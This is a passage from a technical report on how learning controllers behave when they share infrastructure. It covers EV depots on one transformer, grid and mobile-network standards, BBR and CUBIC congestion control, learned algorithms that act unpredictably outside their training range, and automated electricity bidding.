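Most operators have not gone this far. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* that deep reinforcement learning is still at an early stage of use in production data centres. They cite an industry survey in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. Their system lets an expert approve or change each action, and they measured its 4.09% saving in a simulated copy of a data centre. Jadhav and Liu (2026) report in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* that the pumps that cool Frontier, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, still run at fixed setpoints.

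Grid operators are also cautious about learning controllers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with the operator of New England's grid, and their paper, *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, lists its concerns as inaccurate models, changes in the network, unfamiliar faults and unnecessary actions. Unnecessary actions appeared in their simulations, where a policy with no reward for leaving equipment alone moved all 17 of the transformer tap changers it controlled in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. Rewarding it for each device left unchanged reduced the number of adjustments. On a shared network, a neighbour might mistake these needless adjustments for aggression.

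*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* describes a rare published case of a learned controller doing worse than the rules it replaced. The controller ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt for three days, after training in a simulator that engineers had calibrated with site measurements.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
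|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The real runs were short and started from different conditions, so the exact gap is uncertain. But the advantage in simulation had disappeared.

Learning controllers probably waste energy or get switched off by their operators more often than published reports suggest, since a company gains little from describing these failures. Reported successes can also be hard to check. Jadhav and Liu note that other researchers criticised Google's early report of a 40% cut in cooling energy because it lacked peer review and could not be reproduced. The September 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds that studies of prediction models rarely connect accuracy to energy saved. The absence of published conflicts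 between learned controllers is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred, especially as so few sites run two of them side by side.

Engineers usually introduce a learned controller in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, describes a typical plan that moves from simulation to a small physical testbed, then to "shadow mode" in a real data centre, and finally to supervised control of non-critical equipment. In shadow mode, the policy computes actions from live data but the plant does not carry them out. This is a safe way to catch poor decisions, but only supervised control could show how a neighbouring controller would react, because in shadow mode the actions never affect it.

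### Frozen, periodically updated and continually learning controllers

The deployments differ in how a policy changes after it starts work, which determines when it could adapt to a neighbour.

| Update mode | Examples | When it can adapt to a neighbour | What engineers can test beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Zhan and colleagues; the Darmstadt factory | When engineers replace it | The exact policy that will run |
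| Periodically updated | Luo and colleagues; the East China grid software | At the next update | Each new version |
| Continually learning | None of these deployments | While it runs | The learning method, but not the policies it will produce |

A controller with a frozen policy cannot adapt when the plant changes. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt and minerals build up, then recover abruptly when someone cleans them. Sensors drift and engineers recalibrate them. During the trials by Luo and colleagues, engineers also changed the software that passed the controller's commands to the equipment. Daily retraining lets a controller adapt to these changes, but it also lets the controller respond to changes in a neighbour's policy.

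### How two retrained controllers could adapt to each other

The two depots that share a 100 kW transformer show how this could happen even if neither controller models the other. Suppose each controller starts by requesting 50 kW, tries 80 kW in a random 5% of steps, and is rewarded for the power its own depot receives. Overloading reduces the delivered power by 10%, as before. Every night, engineers retrain each controller to prefer whichever request brought in more power on average.

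On the first day, a 50 kW request yields 49.2 kW on average and an 80 kW request yields 54.9 kW, because the neighbour nearly always requests 50 kW. Both controllers therefore switch to 80 kW for the second day. When both request 80 kW, each request yields only 45.5 kW, but a 50 kW request yields even less, 35.4 kW. If the engineers use only the latest day's data, both controllers stay at 80 kW from then on, and each depot receives less power than it did at the start.

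The outcome changes if the controllers keep all their data, as Luo and colleagues did with the data from their learned controller. After the second day, most of the 50 kW requests come from the day when the neighbour was restrained, and most of the 80 kW requests from the day when it was not. Over-requesting therefore looks worse in the combined data, although it gives better results on any given day, and both controllers go back to 50 kW.

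| Retraining | Days in the first 30 when both mainly request 80 kW |
|---|---|
| None (both frozen at 50 kW) | 0 |
| Nightly, latest day's data | 29 |
| Nightly, all data so far | 3 |
| Alternate nights, all data so far | 28 |

In the last row, the engineers retrain one depot's controller one night and the other's the next. Because the controllers no longer change on the same days, the misleading pattern in the data is too weak to keep them restrained. A retrained controller whose neighbour is frozen at 50 kW over-requests from the second day on, however much data it keeps.

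The third row fits prediction 5, that more stored experience lowers aggression. But this result depends on a coincidence of timing that separate companies would be unlikely to maintain, not on the controllers learning to dodge attacks.

Exploration can also start the rivalry. If an overload causes a 20% loss, requesting 50 kW is the better reply to a neighbour that does the same, and with 5% exploration both controllers on average stay at 50 kW. If each tried 80 kW in more than about 7.7% of steps, requesting 80 kW would become the better reply, and retraining on a single day's data would move both controllers to it. Even at 5%, the margin is small enough that random variation in a day's data could produce the same switch.

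These calculations use average results and only two possible requests. A real depot's data would also reflect changing demand, and its controller would have many more options, so learning would be slower and less certain.

### Forty million steps at five minutes each

The agents in Gathering trained for 40 million steps. A controller that acts every five minutes would need about 380 years to take that many. In each three-month cooling trial, the learned controller ran for roughly half the time, or about 13,000 steps, the same number as in 13 of Gathering's 40,000 training episodes. About 650 of those steps were exploratory.

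A controller of this kind could not learn to compete by repeating the training used in Gathering on a live plant. It would have to learn in simulation or from far less data.

Simulation can supply the training steps, but it must include a realistic model of any rival controller. Rawat (2026) concludes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the successes of reinforcement learning depend on accurate simulators. At the Darmstadt factory, the policy lost its advantage on the real equipment even though the simulated electricity and gas totals were within about 6% of the measured ones over two days. Another company's controller would be harder to model than a boiler, because its owner may keep the design secret and change it without notice.

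A controller can plausibly learn from little data when the choice is simple and the benefit is immediate. At five-minute steps, each depot's controller tries 80 kW only about 14 times on the first day, but that is enough, on average, to change its policy. The beam in Gathering is much harder to learn to use, so the 380-year figure makes elaborate attacks unlikely on a slow plant but is weak evidence about simple over-claiming.

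Reaching 40 million steps would also take less time with faster controllers or pooled data. A mobile-network application that acts every 250 milliseconds would take that many steps in about 116 days, although the O-RAN rules require vendors to train such applications before deployment. A vendor that combined five-minute data from 1,000 similar sites would have 40 million steps in about 139 days. Pooling would help a controller learn to exploit a neighbour only if many of the sites had similar neighbours.

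### Rules on retraining

The main requirements of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 are for high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A controller that only saves energy or submits bids may not count as a safety component, even if its actions affect others on the same network.

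The provider of a high-risk system must have it reassessed after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned in advance and that the original assessment covered do not count as substantial. Daily retraining could therefore continue without new assessments if the provider had documented it properly from the start.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The depots have a similar loop, since each controller's requests shape its neighbour's next policy, which then shapes the first controller's later data. But this loop runs through another company's system, so each provider could document its own updates thoroughly and still miss it.

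CISA and its partner agencies have issued guidance on industrial AI, which is advisory in the United States. They warn that models can drift as conditions change. That is a reason to keep updating them, but an updated controller can also disrupt neighbouring controllers. A network operator could require owners to give notice of each update, then compare how every controller on the shared equipment behaves before and after it. Spacing out the updates would make it easier to trace a change to one controller, but at the depots it would also remove the coincidence in timing that kept both near 50 kW.

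## Interface standards and what controllers can observe

A controller can learn to exploit or cooperate with a neighbour only if its observations contain some sign of that neighbour. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues give the agent its view as 1,008 numbers, three colour values for each of 336 squares. The agent appears blue in its own view and its rival appears red, so one red square is enough to identify the rival and show where to aim. The view is up to date at every step and has no noise.

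An infrastructure controller's sensors measure its own equipment. They may also measure a shared physical quantity, such as voltage or queue length, which everyone on the network affects at once. If the voltage at a vehicle depot drops, the cause could be another depot, households cooking dinner or a change at a transformer upstream. The controller could learn which neighbour did what only from telemetry, and standards and contracts determine who receives it.

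### Substations: IEC 61850

Protection devices in substations can observe one another most directly. Under IEC 61850, a relay can broadcast a short message on the substation's local network when it orders a trip or a breaker changes position. Every device configured to listen receives the message within 3 milliseconds, the limit SEL gives for trip messages. A relay can therefore receive notice of another relay's action before it could detect that action from the current.

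These devices can observe one another well, but they follow fixed logic and usually have one owner, so there is no learning controller with a rival to attack. The same family of standards also applies outside the substation. QualityLogic (2019) expects IEC 61850 to be important for communicating with large generators and batteries, and describes IEEE 2030.5 as a way to monitor smaller ones and manage them in groups, such as all the inverters on one feeder.

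### Small generators: IEEE 1547 and 2030.5

IEEE Std 1547-2018, a standard for connecting small generators and batteries to local grids, requires each device to have a communication interface. The device must report its active and reactive power, voltage, frequency, alarms, operating status, connection status, and storage charge level through this interface. It must answer requests within 30 seconds. IEEE 2030.5 is one of three protocols that can carry the data.

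The utility decides whether to use the interface. Narang, Ingram and colleagues (2020) say in *Clause-by-Clause Summary of Requirements in IEEE Standard 1547-2018* that the default could be to leave it unused. According to NLR's *Informative Background on the Interoperability Requirements in IEEE Std 1547-2018*, utilities that do collect data generally base how closely they monitor a project on its size and connection voltage. The smallest devices are therefore often the least visible, as they were before the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

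These requirements do not provide for sharing one owner's readings with another owner's controller. A household battery's controller can detect its neighbours only through the local voltage, whereas a company that manages thousands of batteries can observe its whole fleet.

The interface also accepts commands, and one of them resembles the beam in Gathering. Anyone with the right access can set "permit service" to "disabled", which makes the device stop supplying power and disconnect. Unlike the beam, this command doesn't need to be aimed, but the utility or the device's manager would normally control access. The standard leaves cybersecurity requirements to local agreements and regulators. Narang and colleagues suggest that regulators and utilities consider a security review wherever an outside party, such as a manufacturer or fleet manager, uses the interface.

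Without that access, a controller could disconnect its neighbour only by pushing the voltage out of range. Devices close together experience similar voltages, so it might disconnect itself too. To avoid that, it would need data showing that its neighbour's trip limits were tighter than its own. The neighbour's interface provides those limits, but again only to someone with access.

The neighbour might also be gone only briefly. After a trip, a device waits for voltage and frequency to return to normal, then for a set delay of up to 600 seconds, not counting any random delay or gradual restart. A controller that acts every five minutes takes at most two steps during that set delay. Since an attack is worthwhile only if the removal lasts longer than the attack, the controller would have to succeed in a single step.

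### Base stations: O-RAN's E2 interface

On a mobile network, the E2 interface connects base-station equipment to the shared controller that runs the xApps. ETSI's *E2 interface* (2024), the European edition of the O-RAN specification, describes a point-to-point link. Each piece of equipment connects to only one such controller, which can connect to many pieces of equipment. The link has to be fast enough for xApps, and it offers five services:

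- Report: the base station sends data whenever a chosen event occurs, and carries on.
- Insert: it sends data, pauses what it was doing and waits a set time for instructions.
- Control: the shared controller sends a command.
- Policy: the shared controller gives the base station a rule to apply whenever a chosen event occurs.
- Query: the shared controller asks for specific information.

After an xApp sends a control command, the base station can confirm that it carried out the command or report why it failed. This confirmation does not show whether another xApp later overrides the setting. If the base station also reports the setting, the xApp could detect the change but not its source. Some changes in performance come from the base station itself, whose internal control loops can run in under 10 milliseconds, according to ETSI's 2026 description of the O-RAN architecture.

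The platform that hosts the xApps has more information than any single xApp. Subscriptions and configuration data are enough to reveal direct conflicts, as Sharma and colleagues note. LTE Beginners' *NEAR-RT RIC Architecture* (2024), a summary of the specification, lists a service through which an xApp can request guidance from the platform on avoiding conflicts. *74 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since July 2024* announced the O-RAN Alliance's first technical report on mitigating conflicts between xApps. However, Sharma and colleagues, writing in 2025, found no standard mechanism for detecting or resolving these conflicts.

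An xApp may be able to harm a rival xApp without observing it. E2 can report individual phones' identities and carry commands for a single phone or cell. If two xApps served different groups of customers, and the operator let each xApp control every phone, one could learn to give the other's customers worse service. The operator could prevent this by limiting which phones each xApp controls.

| Setting | Information | Recipient | Speed | Can one controller see another's action? |
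|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Image of nearby squares | Each agent | Every step | Yes, if the rival is in view |
| IEC 61850 | Trips and breaker positions | Chosen devices in the substation | About 3 milliseconds for trips | Yes |
| IEEE 1547 and 2030.5 | Power, voltage, status and stored energy | The utility or the device's manager | Reply within 30 seconds | Usually only its effect |
| O-RAN E2 | Data on cells and phones | The shared controller and its xApps | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Usually only its effect |

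### Deterring a rival that nobody can see

Game theorists call this situation imperfect monitoring. The parties see only a signal that depends on one another's actions, not the actions themselves. When the signal is noisy, a defection is hard to tell from bad luck, so any effective deterrent will sometimes punish a cooperator.

The two depots on the 100 kW transformer show what this costs. Suppose that their controllers have no live reading of the power delivered, only an alarm that signals an overload. Household demand sometimes sets it off when both depots are holding back, and it sometimes fails to sound when one over-requests. After each alarm, both depots request 80 kW for N steps and then return to 50 kW. With the usual payoffs, holding back is worthwhile if

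T − R ≤ γ (d − f) L

where d is the chance of an alarm when one depot over-requests, f is the chance of one when neither does, and L is the discounted loss from starting a punishment. The left side is the gain from over-requesting once. The right side depends on how much more likely an alarm becomes, so an alarm that sounds equally often in both cases deters nothing. The loss is

L = A (R − P) / (1 + γfA), with A = (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

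Here A is the discounted length of the punishment. False alarms make L smaller, because when punishments are frequent anyway, a controller loses less by causing one. The table uses the fixed 10% loss and a discount factor of 0.99. It assumes that false alarms do not themselves reduce the power delivered.

| Alarm when neither over-requests | Alarm when one does | Shortest punishment that deters | Average power per depot |
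|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2 steps | 50 kW |
| 2% | 100% | 2 steps | 49.8 kW |
| 20% | 100% | 2 steps | 48.6 kW |
| 20% | 50% | 14 steps | 46.3 kW |
| 20% | 40% | none | 45 kW |

As long as deterrence works, neither depot over-requests except as punishment, so every punishment follows a false alarm. In the fourth row, the depots hold back for only five steps out of 19 on average and lose most of the benefit of cooperating. Harsher punishment makes this worse. If they used grim trigger, a false-alarm rate of 2% would end cooperation for good after an average of 50 steps, or about four hours at five minutes per step.

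With more than two depots, punishment would also hit innocent ones, even if the alarm were perfect.

### Bidding agents that see only prices

Learning agents can sometimes punish defection even when they have limited information. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four competing generators on a network with seven connection points. Each agent saw its own output, its own profit, and the price at every connection point, but not its rivals' bids. In this market, cooperation means keeping prices high at customers' expense.

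After training, the researchers forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit and watched how the others responded. They ran this test in three of their 18 simulated markets, chosen partly because the agents in them could gain by deviating. In two of the three, the other generators lowered their bids, which cut the deviator's profit, and later raised them again. In one of these two, one generator hardly reacted and left the punishing to the other two, possibly because they could manage without it. Punishing is costly even for the generators that benefit from it, so each has a reason to leave it to the others.

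The punishments disappeared when the researchers retrained the agents with a very low discount factor and little memory. But bids did not consistently fall, probably because limits on the power lines gave some generators local market power. High prices alone therefore do not show that agents are cooperating.

The test was easier than a real market because demand, costs and the power network stayed fixed in each run. Once exploration had ended, an unexpected price change had to come from a rival. The agents could not see which rival had deviated, but they did not have to distinguish a deviation from the effects of a hot afternoon or a broken power line. During training, the neural networks that evaluated each agent's bids could also use joint information about the market, which rival companies would be unlikely to share. The punishments have not been tested under realistic noise.

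### Who should see more?

If each depot could see the other's requests, neither would need to punish a false alarm, and they could share the transformer with almost no loss. Better information can also prevent accidental clashes. In the xTRUCE experiment, language-model xApps found feasible targets much sooner when the arbiter reported which limit they had hit.

The same information could help a controller exploit its neighbours. It could learn which depot has a shield that always yields, and over-request only when that depot is charging. If generators could see one another's bids, they could punish a price cut more quickly and accurately, which would make high prices easier to sustain. Australia's reform of what its electricity market discloses raises this problem in practice.

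The harm comes mainly from what rivals can see, so network operators can avoid much of it by keeping detailed readings private. An operator that metered each depot could charge the one that caused an overload without showing either depot the other's data, and neither would have to retaliate. This works only if the operator collects the data, which IEEE 1547 makes possible but does not require, and acts on it fairly. It would not prevent collusion based on public prices.

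### Which predictions need a visible rival

Predictions 2 and 5 depend most on whether a controller can identify and target a rival. A longer removal can encourage attacks only if a controller can remove its rival without also removing itself. Prediction 5 assumes that experience helps agents dodge attacks, which requires them to see an attack coming.

The first half of prediction 4 also depends on targeting, because attacking was the harder skill in Gathering due to the need to aim at a moving rival. Over-requesting at a depot requires no aim, so a larger neural network should make little difference. But identifying one neighbour from small changes in voltage could be harder than aiming the beam, and a larger network might matter there. The second half of prediction 4 depends less on targeting, since controllers can coordinate through a shared signal or an arbiter without identifying one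 another.

For prediction 3, visibility affects the direction of a longer horizon's effect, because it makes both attacks and retaliation easier to target. When controllers have only a noisy shared signal, a longer horizon has less effect in either direction.

Predictions 1 and 6 can hold even when a controller cannot observe its rivals, provided that aggression includes displacement. A depot's controller can learn from the power it receives that requesting more gets it more when capacity is short. It would then take power from any others sharing the transformer, even if its observations did not show that they existed.

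## Internet congestion control as a field case of competing controllers

Companies already run competing controllers on shared internet equipment without agreeing on how to divide its capacity. When two people in a household download large files from different companies, both downloads pass through the same connection. Each company's server uses a congestion control algorithm to set its sending rate. Philip, Seshan and colleagues explain in *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* that most internet providers forward packets in the order they arrive. A sender that transmits twice as fast as its rival therefore gets twice as much of a full link.

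Internet congestion control is the closest deployed counterpart to gridworld agents competing for a scarce resource. A sender cannot remove a rival from play, as an agent in Gathering can, but it can leave the rival with almost no capacity. It observes only its own lost packets, delays and how quickly the receiver confirms its data, so it cannot see its rivals.

The first congestion control algorithm followed a series of "congestion collapses" in 1986 (Brown, Kothari and colleagues, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, 2023). For years, almost every sender used the same family of algorithms, but companies now choose their own. *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the 20,000 most popular websites and found an undocumented family of algorithms on 6% of them, including sites run by Hulu and Apple.

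Senders can end up with unequal shares of bandwidth because of an algorithm's fixed design, because a learned algorithm meets conditions outside its training range, or because a company chooses a more aggressive algorithm. Only the company's choice resembles a social dilemma.

### How CUBIC and BBR choose a rate

The two most common congestion control algorithms on web servers are CUBIC and BBR. Google introduced BBR in 2016. Both algorithms follow fixed rules written by people and do not learn.

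CUBIC treats a lost packet as a sign that the link is full. It controls its window, the amount of data it can have in transit before the receiver confirms any of it. If the window was W packets at the last loss, then s seconds later it is

window = W + 0.4 (s − K)³, where K = ∛(0.75 W)

The loss cuts the window to 70% of W. The window then grows quickly at first, more slowly as it nears W, which it reaches after K seconds, and then faster again until the next loss. When W is 500 packets, K is about 7 seconds. Packets that arrive faster than the link can carry them wait in a buffer, so CUBIC keeps filling the buffer until it overflows.

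The first version of BBR largely ignores losses. It estimates the available bandwidth from the fastest delivery rate in the last ten round trips, and the length of the empty path from the shortest round-trip time it has measured. It normally sends at the estimated bandwidth. In every eight round trips, it sends 25% faster for one to look for spare capacity, then 25% slower for the next to clear any queue. It also limits its data in transit to

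2 × estimated bandwidth × estimated round-trip time

If BBR measures no shorter round trip for 10 seconds, it cuts its data in transit to four packets for 200 milliseconds. This is meant to drain the queue so that BBR can measure the empty path again. When only BBR flows (each one connection's stream of packets) share a link, they make these cuts at the same time and the queue drains. CUBIC flows do not make these cuts, so the queue does not drain when BBR shares a link with them.

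### A probe that misreads the queue

Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, tested every mix of BBR and CUBIC among ten flows sharing an emulated link of 100 megabits per second with a 40-millisecond round trip. The bandwidth-delay product, which is the amount of data the path holds with no queue, was 500 kilobytes, and the buffer held 1.5 times as much. Each run lasted two minutes.

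The BBR flows consistently took more than their proportional share, especially when they were in the minority. Philip and colleagues describe an extreme case from earlier tests, in which one BBR flow took 40% of a link whether it shared the link with one CUBIC flow or 16. With 16, each CUBIC flow got less than 4%.

In the runs by Scherrer and colleagues, the imbalance was greatest when the shares swung back and forth. They explain the swings using one flow of each kind:

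1. BBR almost stops sending to measure the empty path, but CUBIC continues. If CUBIC's window is large, its packets keep the queue from draining.
2. BBR mistakes the remaining queue for part of the path. In one run, its estimate of the round-trip time was about 34% too high.
3. The higher estimate raises BBR's limit on data in transit. BBR sends more, packets are lost, and CUBIC cuts its window.
4. The two flows keep the buffer occupied, so BBR never measures a shorter round trip. It keeps the wrong estimate for 10 seconds.
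5. At the next probe, CUBIC's window is small and the queue drains. BBR corrects its estimate and sends less, and CUBIC grows until it can mislead BBR again.

The shares would stay constant if CUBIC's window had the same size at every probe. Scherrer and colleagues prove that this balance is unstable if a small increase in the window at one probe causes a larger decrease at the next. For example, if each deviation is 1.5 times the last and in the opposite direction, a window 10 packets too large at one probe is 15 packets too small at the next. Fast links, long delays and large buffers made this instability more likely.

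This is dynamic instability. BBR needs no strategy to take the larger share, and its rule contains no reward or model of CUBIC. Which algorithm gets the larger share can also depend on the buffer size, which the network's owner sets. In *BBR Fairness Evaluation Using NS-3*, Tang (2024) simulated one BBR flow competing with one CUBIC flow. BBR dominated when the buffer was 0.8 or 1.5 times the bandwidth-delay product, the lead alternated at three times, and CUBIC took over at six times.

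Fixing the oscillation did not make the bandwidth shares equal. BBR's second version has tighter limits on data in transit, which stopped the oscillation in tests by Scherrer and colleagues but often left BBR with less than its share. The third version, which probes for bandwidth more aggressively, was also stable but took more than its share. *BBRv3 in the public Internet* (Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues, 2024) found that, with explicit congestion signals switched on, one flow of the third version could take more than 99% of the bandwidth from five CUBIC flows.

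The results for the first version still matter in practice because Ware, Philip and colleagues (2024) found in *CCAnalyzer* that it was widely used at large content delivery networks, which store copies of popular material close to users.

### A measure of displacement

A single score for equality can hide which algorithm displaced the other. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, give two cases in which three BBR flows compete with one CUBIC flow. Both have the same equality score, but CUBIC dominates in one and BBR in the other. Their alternative, relative harm, compares a flow's speed alone with its speed next to rivals:

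relative harm = (speed alone − speed with rivals) / speed alone − the loss expected from equal sharing

If a CUBIC flow gets 100 megabits per second alone and 30 alongside one BBR flow, it has lost 70% of its throughput. Equal sharing would have reduced its throughput by 50%, so the relative harm is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A negative value means the flow got more than an equal share.

Ware and colleagues found that, by this measure, the third version of BBR harms CUBIC much less than the first does, although some cases showed no improvement. Engineers could use a similar measure for vehicle depots or mobile-network applications, because it requires only a controller's results with and without its neighbours. It would detect displacement but wouldn't show whether an incentive or a poor design caused it.

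### Learned algorithms outside their training range

Researchers have also trained congestion control algorithms by reinforcement learning. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, compared three of these (Orca, Sage and Astraea) with CUBIC, BBRv3 and Vivace, which adjusts its sending rate by trial and error as it runs. They used the developers' pre-trained models for Orca, Sage and Astraea, and analysed 6,270 flows over 404 hours on an emulated network.

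| Algorithm | Two flows of the same kind, equal delays | One flow against one CUBIC flow |
|---|---|---|
| Orca | Often worse than two to one | Dominates with small buffers, often yields with large ones |
| Sage | Mostly even within its training range | Yields within its training range, erratic outside it |
| Astraea | Even within its training range, less even outside it | Yields more as buffers grow |
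| Vivace | Mostly even, except on slow links | Yields |
| BBR, third version | Even, except with large buffers | Dominates with small and medium buffers |

When two Orca flows competed and the buffer equalled the bandwidth-delay product, one consistently got more than twice the throughput of the other. Both flows used the same policy, so the gap cannot come from one having a more aggressive policy. Orca's developers had expected it to share fairly, partly because it builds on CUBIC.

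Start order affected how Orca and CUBIC shared bandwidth. With the same buffer size and a 100-millisecond round trip, Orca dominated if it started first, but the two converged to a fair split if CUBIC did. Mazilu and colleagues suggest that an Orca flow that starts second never observes the empty path, so it underestimates the path's capacity. If so, a flow that starts late can get less bandwidth because of its own incomplete measurements, even if the competing flow does nothing to exclude it.

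Astraea gives the clearest evidence about how training range affects fairness. Its reward included fairness, and several agents trained together with round trips of 10 to 140 milliseconds. Two Astraea flows shared the link almost evenly within that range, but less evenly when both had round trips of 160 to 200 milliseconds. When four flows with 200-millisecond round trips started one after another, the first took far more bandwidth than the later ones. The policy and its training reward were the same throughout, so new incentives cannot explain the difference.

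The learned algorithms also made mistakes without competing traffic. In one test, a single flow used a link whose capacity and delay changed every 10 seconds. Astraea treated a longer path as congestion and slowed down, reaching less than half the best possible speed. CUBIC did best. Slowing down unnecessarily and competing too aggressively can both result from observations that the training did not cover.

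A test environment can also hide these problems. Mazilu and colleagues found that the published configuration for Astraea enabled fair queueing, which makes the link itself share capacity evenly. They think this may explain why Astraea looked fairer in its developers' tests than in their own.

### A fairness term can backfire

Astraea's results suggest that adding fairness to the reward can help. *Fair-Aurora*, a course project by Mbrice and Liu (2026), shows how it can go wrong. They modified Aurora, an earlier learned algorithm that trains with no rivals and has a reward for high speed, low delay and few losses. Their new reward subtracts

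λ × max(0, own speed − estimated capacity / number of flows)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent estimates the capacity from its own traffic, so the penalty does not directly measure what a rival receives.

Mbrice and Liu ran each modified agent against an unmodified Aurora agent in a simple simulator and used Jain's index to measure how equally they shared. For two flows, the index is 1 if they share equally, 0.9 if one gets twice as much as the other, and 0.5 if one gets everything. They then ran some of the agents against CUBIC.

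| Change to Aurora | Jain's index against unmodified Aurora | Speed as a multiple of CUBIC's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.901 | 9.5 |
| Fairness penalty, λ = 2 | 0.876 | 13.0 |
| Fairness penalty, λ = 5 | 0.638 | not tested |
| Extra observations about competition | 0.863 | 11.4 |
| Penalty for packet loss raised fourfold | 0.873 | 5.2 |

None of the modified agents shared the link with an unmodified agent as evenly as two unmodified agents shared it with each other. The agent with the strongest fairness penalty did worst. Mbrice and Liu suggest that the agent learned to speed up before its rival arrived, while it faced no penalty, and then did not yield. They did not test that explanation, and they trained each variant only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

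A moderate fairness penalty increased the imbalance when Aurora competed with CUBIC, while making Aurora more sensitive to packet loss nearly halved it. Sensitivity to loss makes Aurora behave more like CUBIC, which slows down after every loss. A shared response to congestion may therefore help controllers from different manufacturers more than a fairness term tuned to one training partner.

### When companies choose the algorithm

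A company can compare congestion control algorithms and deploy whichever gives its customers faster speeds. *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) treats this choice as a game in which each website picks CUBIC or BBR to maximise its speed on a shared link, given what the others use.

When few flows use BBR, each gets more than an equal share of the bandwidth, so a website using CUBIC gains by switching to BBR. This advantage shrinks as more websites switch. If the advantage disappears before every website has switched, the result is a stable mix in which a website would lose speed by changing from either algorithm to the other. Otherwise, every website ends up using BBR.

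Mishra and colleagues predicted a mix for most realistic networks, with more CUBIC flows where buffers are larger. They checked this on a testbed with 50 flows, trying different mixes to find those in which no flow would gain by switching. The results matched the model except with very large buffers. In a separate test with unequal delays, the flows with the shortest round trips stayed with CUBIC.

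Mishra and colleagues surveyed popular websites and found in 2024 that the share using BBR had shrunk since 2019, which is consistent with this prediction. But companies may have switched for reasons other than speed, so the survey does not show that the game caused the change.

Choosing between CUBIC and BBR also fails the test for a social dilemma if only speed matters. Ten flows on a full 100-megabit link average 10 megabits per second each, whether all use CUBIC or all use BBR. Mutual "cooperation" and mutual "defection" therefore have the same payoff (R = P), as at the depots when an overload wastes nothing. In one of the tests by Mishra and colleagues, queueing delay fell when every flow used BBR, so widespread adoption could leave everyone better off.

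The model also covers only long, steady transfers. Taht (2022) started a mailing-list discussion of the paper. Neal Cardwell of Google replied there that BBR was designed to cope with the random losses that occur as short flows come and go, not to beat CUBIC in long, steady transfers. On a very fast long-distance path, he said, CUBIC cannot use its fair share if new flows cause losses more often than about every 40 seconds. A company can thus adopt BBR for better performance without intending to displace anyone.

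Opening several connections at once is closer to a dilemma. Philip and colleagues found that the file-sharing service Mega does this to transfer a single file, which helps it take most of a link's capacity. Suppose two services share 100 megabits per second, divided equally among their connections. With one connection each, both services get 50. If one opens four, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both open four, each gets 50 again. But if the extra connections cause losses that waste any capacity, each gets less than 50, and the choice is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

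In this game, the company chooses the strategy, like the manager who keeps whichever depot controller charges more vehicles. Mega's motive is unclear, since it may just have wanted faster downloads. Brown and colleagues write more generally that companies appear to be developing proprietary, more aggressive algorithms.

Some theory predicts a much worse outcome. According to *Near Rationality and Competitive Equilibria in Networked Systems*, purely selfish senders using one older algorithm would turn off congestion control, which would probably make the network collapse. This has not happened. The paper suggests that the gain may be too small to justify the effort of changing a computer's standard software. That explanation is less convincing for a large company, which can develop a new algorithm once and use it for millions of users.

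Reputation and technical standards also restrain companies. Criticism of BBR's first version helped persuade Google to develop a gentler second version. Its weak results against rivals led to a more aggressive third version, which all Google sites used by 2025. Ware and colleagues report that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, requires BBR to coexist better with CUBIC before it can become a standard. People update BBR periodically, and their changes have made it both more and less aggressive.

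### How often algorithms compete outside the laboratory

Most of these measurements come from testbeds, where researchers deliberately make long flows compete. Brown and colleagues point out that such experiments show how algorithms interact, but not how often they do. Two algorithms compete only if their flows last long enough, share a bottleneck and wait in the same queue. Brown and colleagues argue that this is rare because most flows are short, video streams need only a limited speed, and many providers keep different customers' traffic apart.

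Brown and colleagues looked for competition in nearly 10,000 speed tests from June 2023. About 4,100 had enough data to analyse. In all but 35 of these, the application or the receiver limited the speed, or the flow appeared to use a mobile network, which usually keeps users' traffic separate. Most of the 35 showed few changes in speed. Brown and colleagues say this cannot settle the question, because a speed test does not show what a more aggressive algorithm would have gained.

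Their argument is weaker for a home connection carrying several large downloads, where Mega's behaviour would matter, but it does show why an aggressive algorithm may have little effect on most traffic. Providers could extend that protection by setting the shares of capacity themselves. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (2024) proposes Recursive Congestion Shares, a system in which a flow's share does not depend on its sender's algorithm. A company would then have no reason to choose a more aggressive algorithm to take capacity from others.

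## Market data on automated electricity bidding

Electricity bidding puts controllers in direct competition and produces detailed public records. In Australia's national market, researchers can see what each large battery offered in every five-minute interval. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) uses these records to test whether batteries hold back supply when selling more would hurt rivals that use the same bidding software.

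The most expensive offer that the market operator accepts in a region sets the clearing price, which every seller there receives. A battery's owner divides the offer among ten price bands. The owner must set the ten prices the day before, but can move quantities between bands until shortly before each interval. An owner who is waiting for a better price keeps the battery's capacity in the expensive bands.

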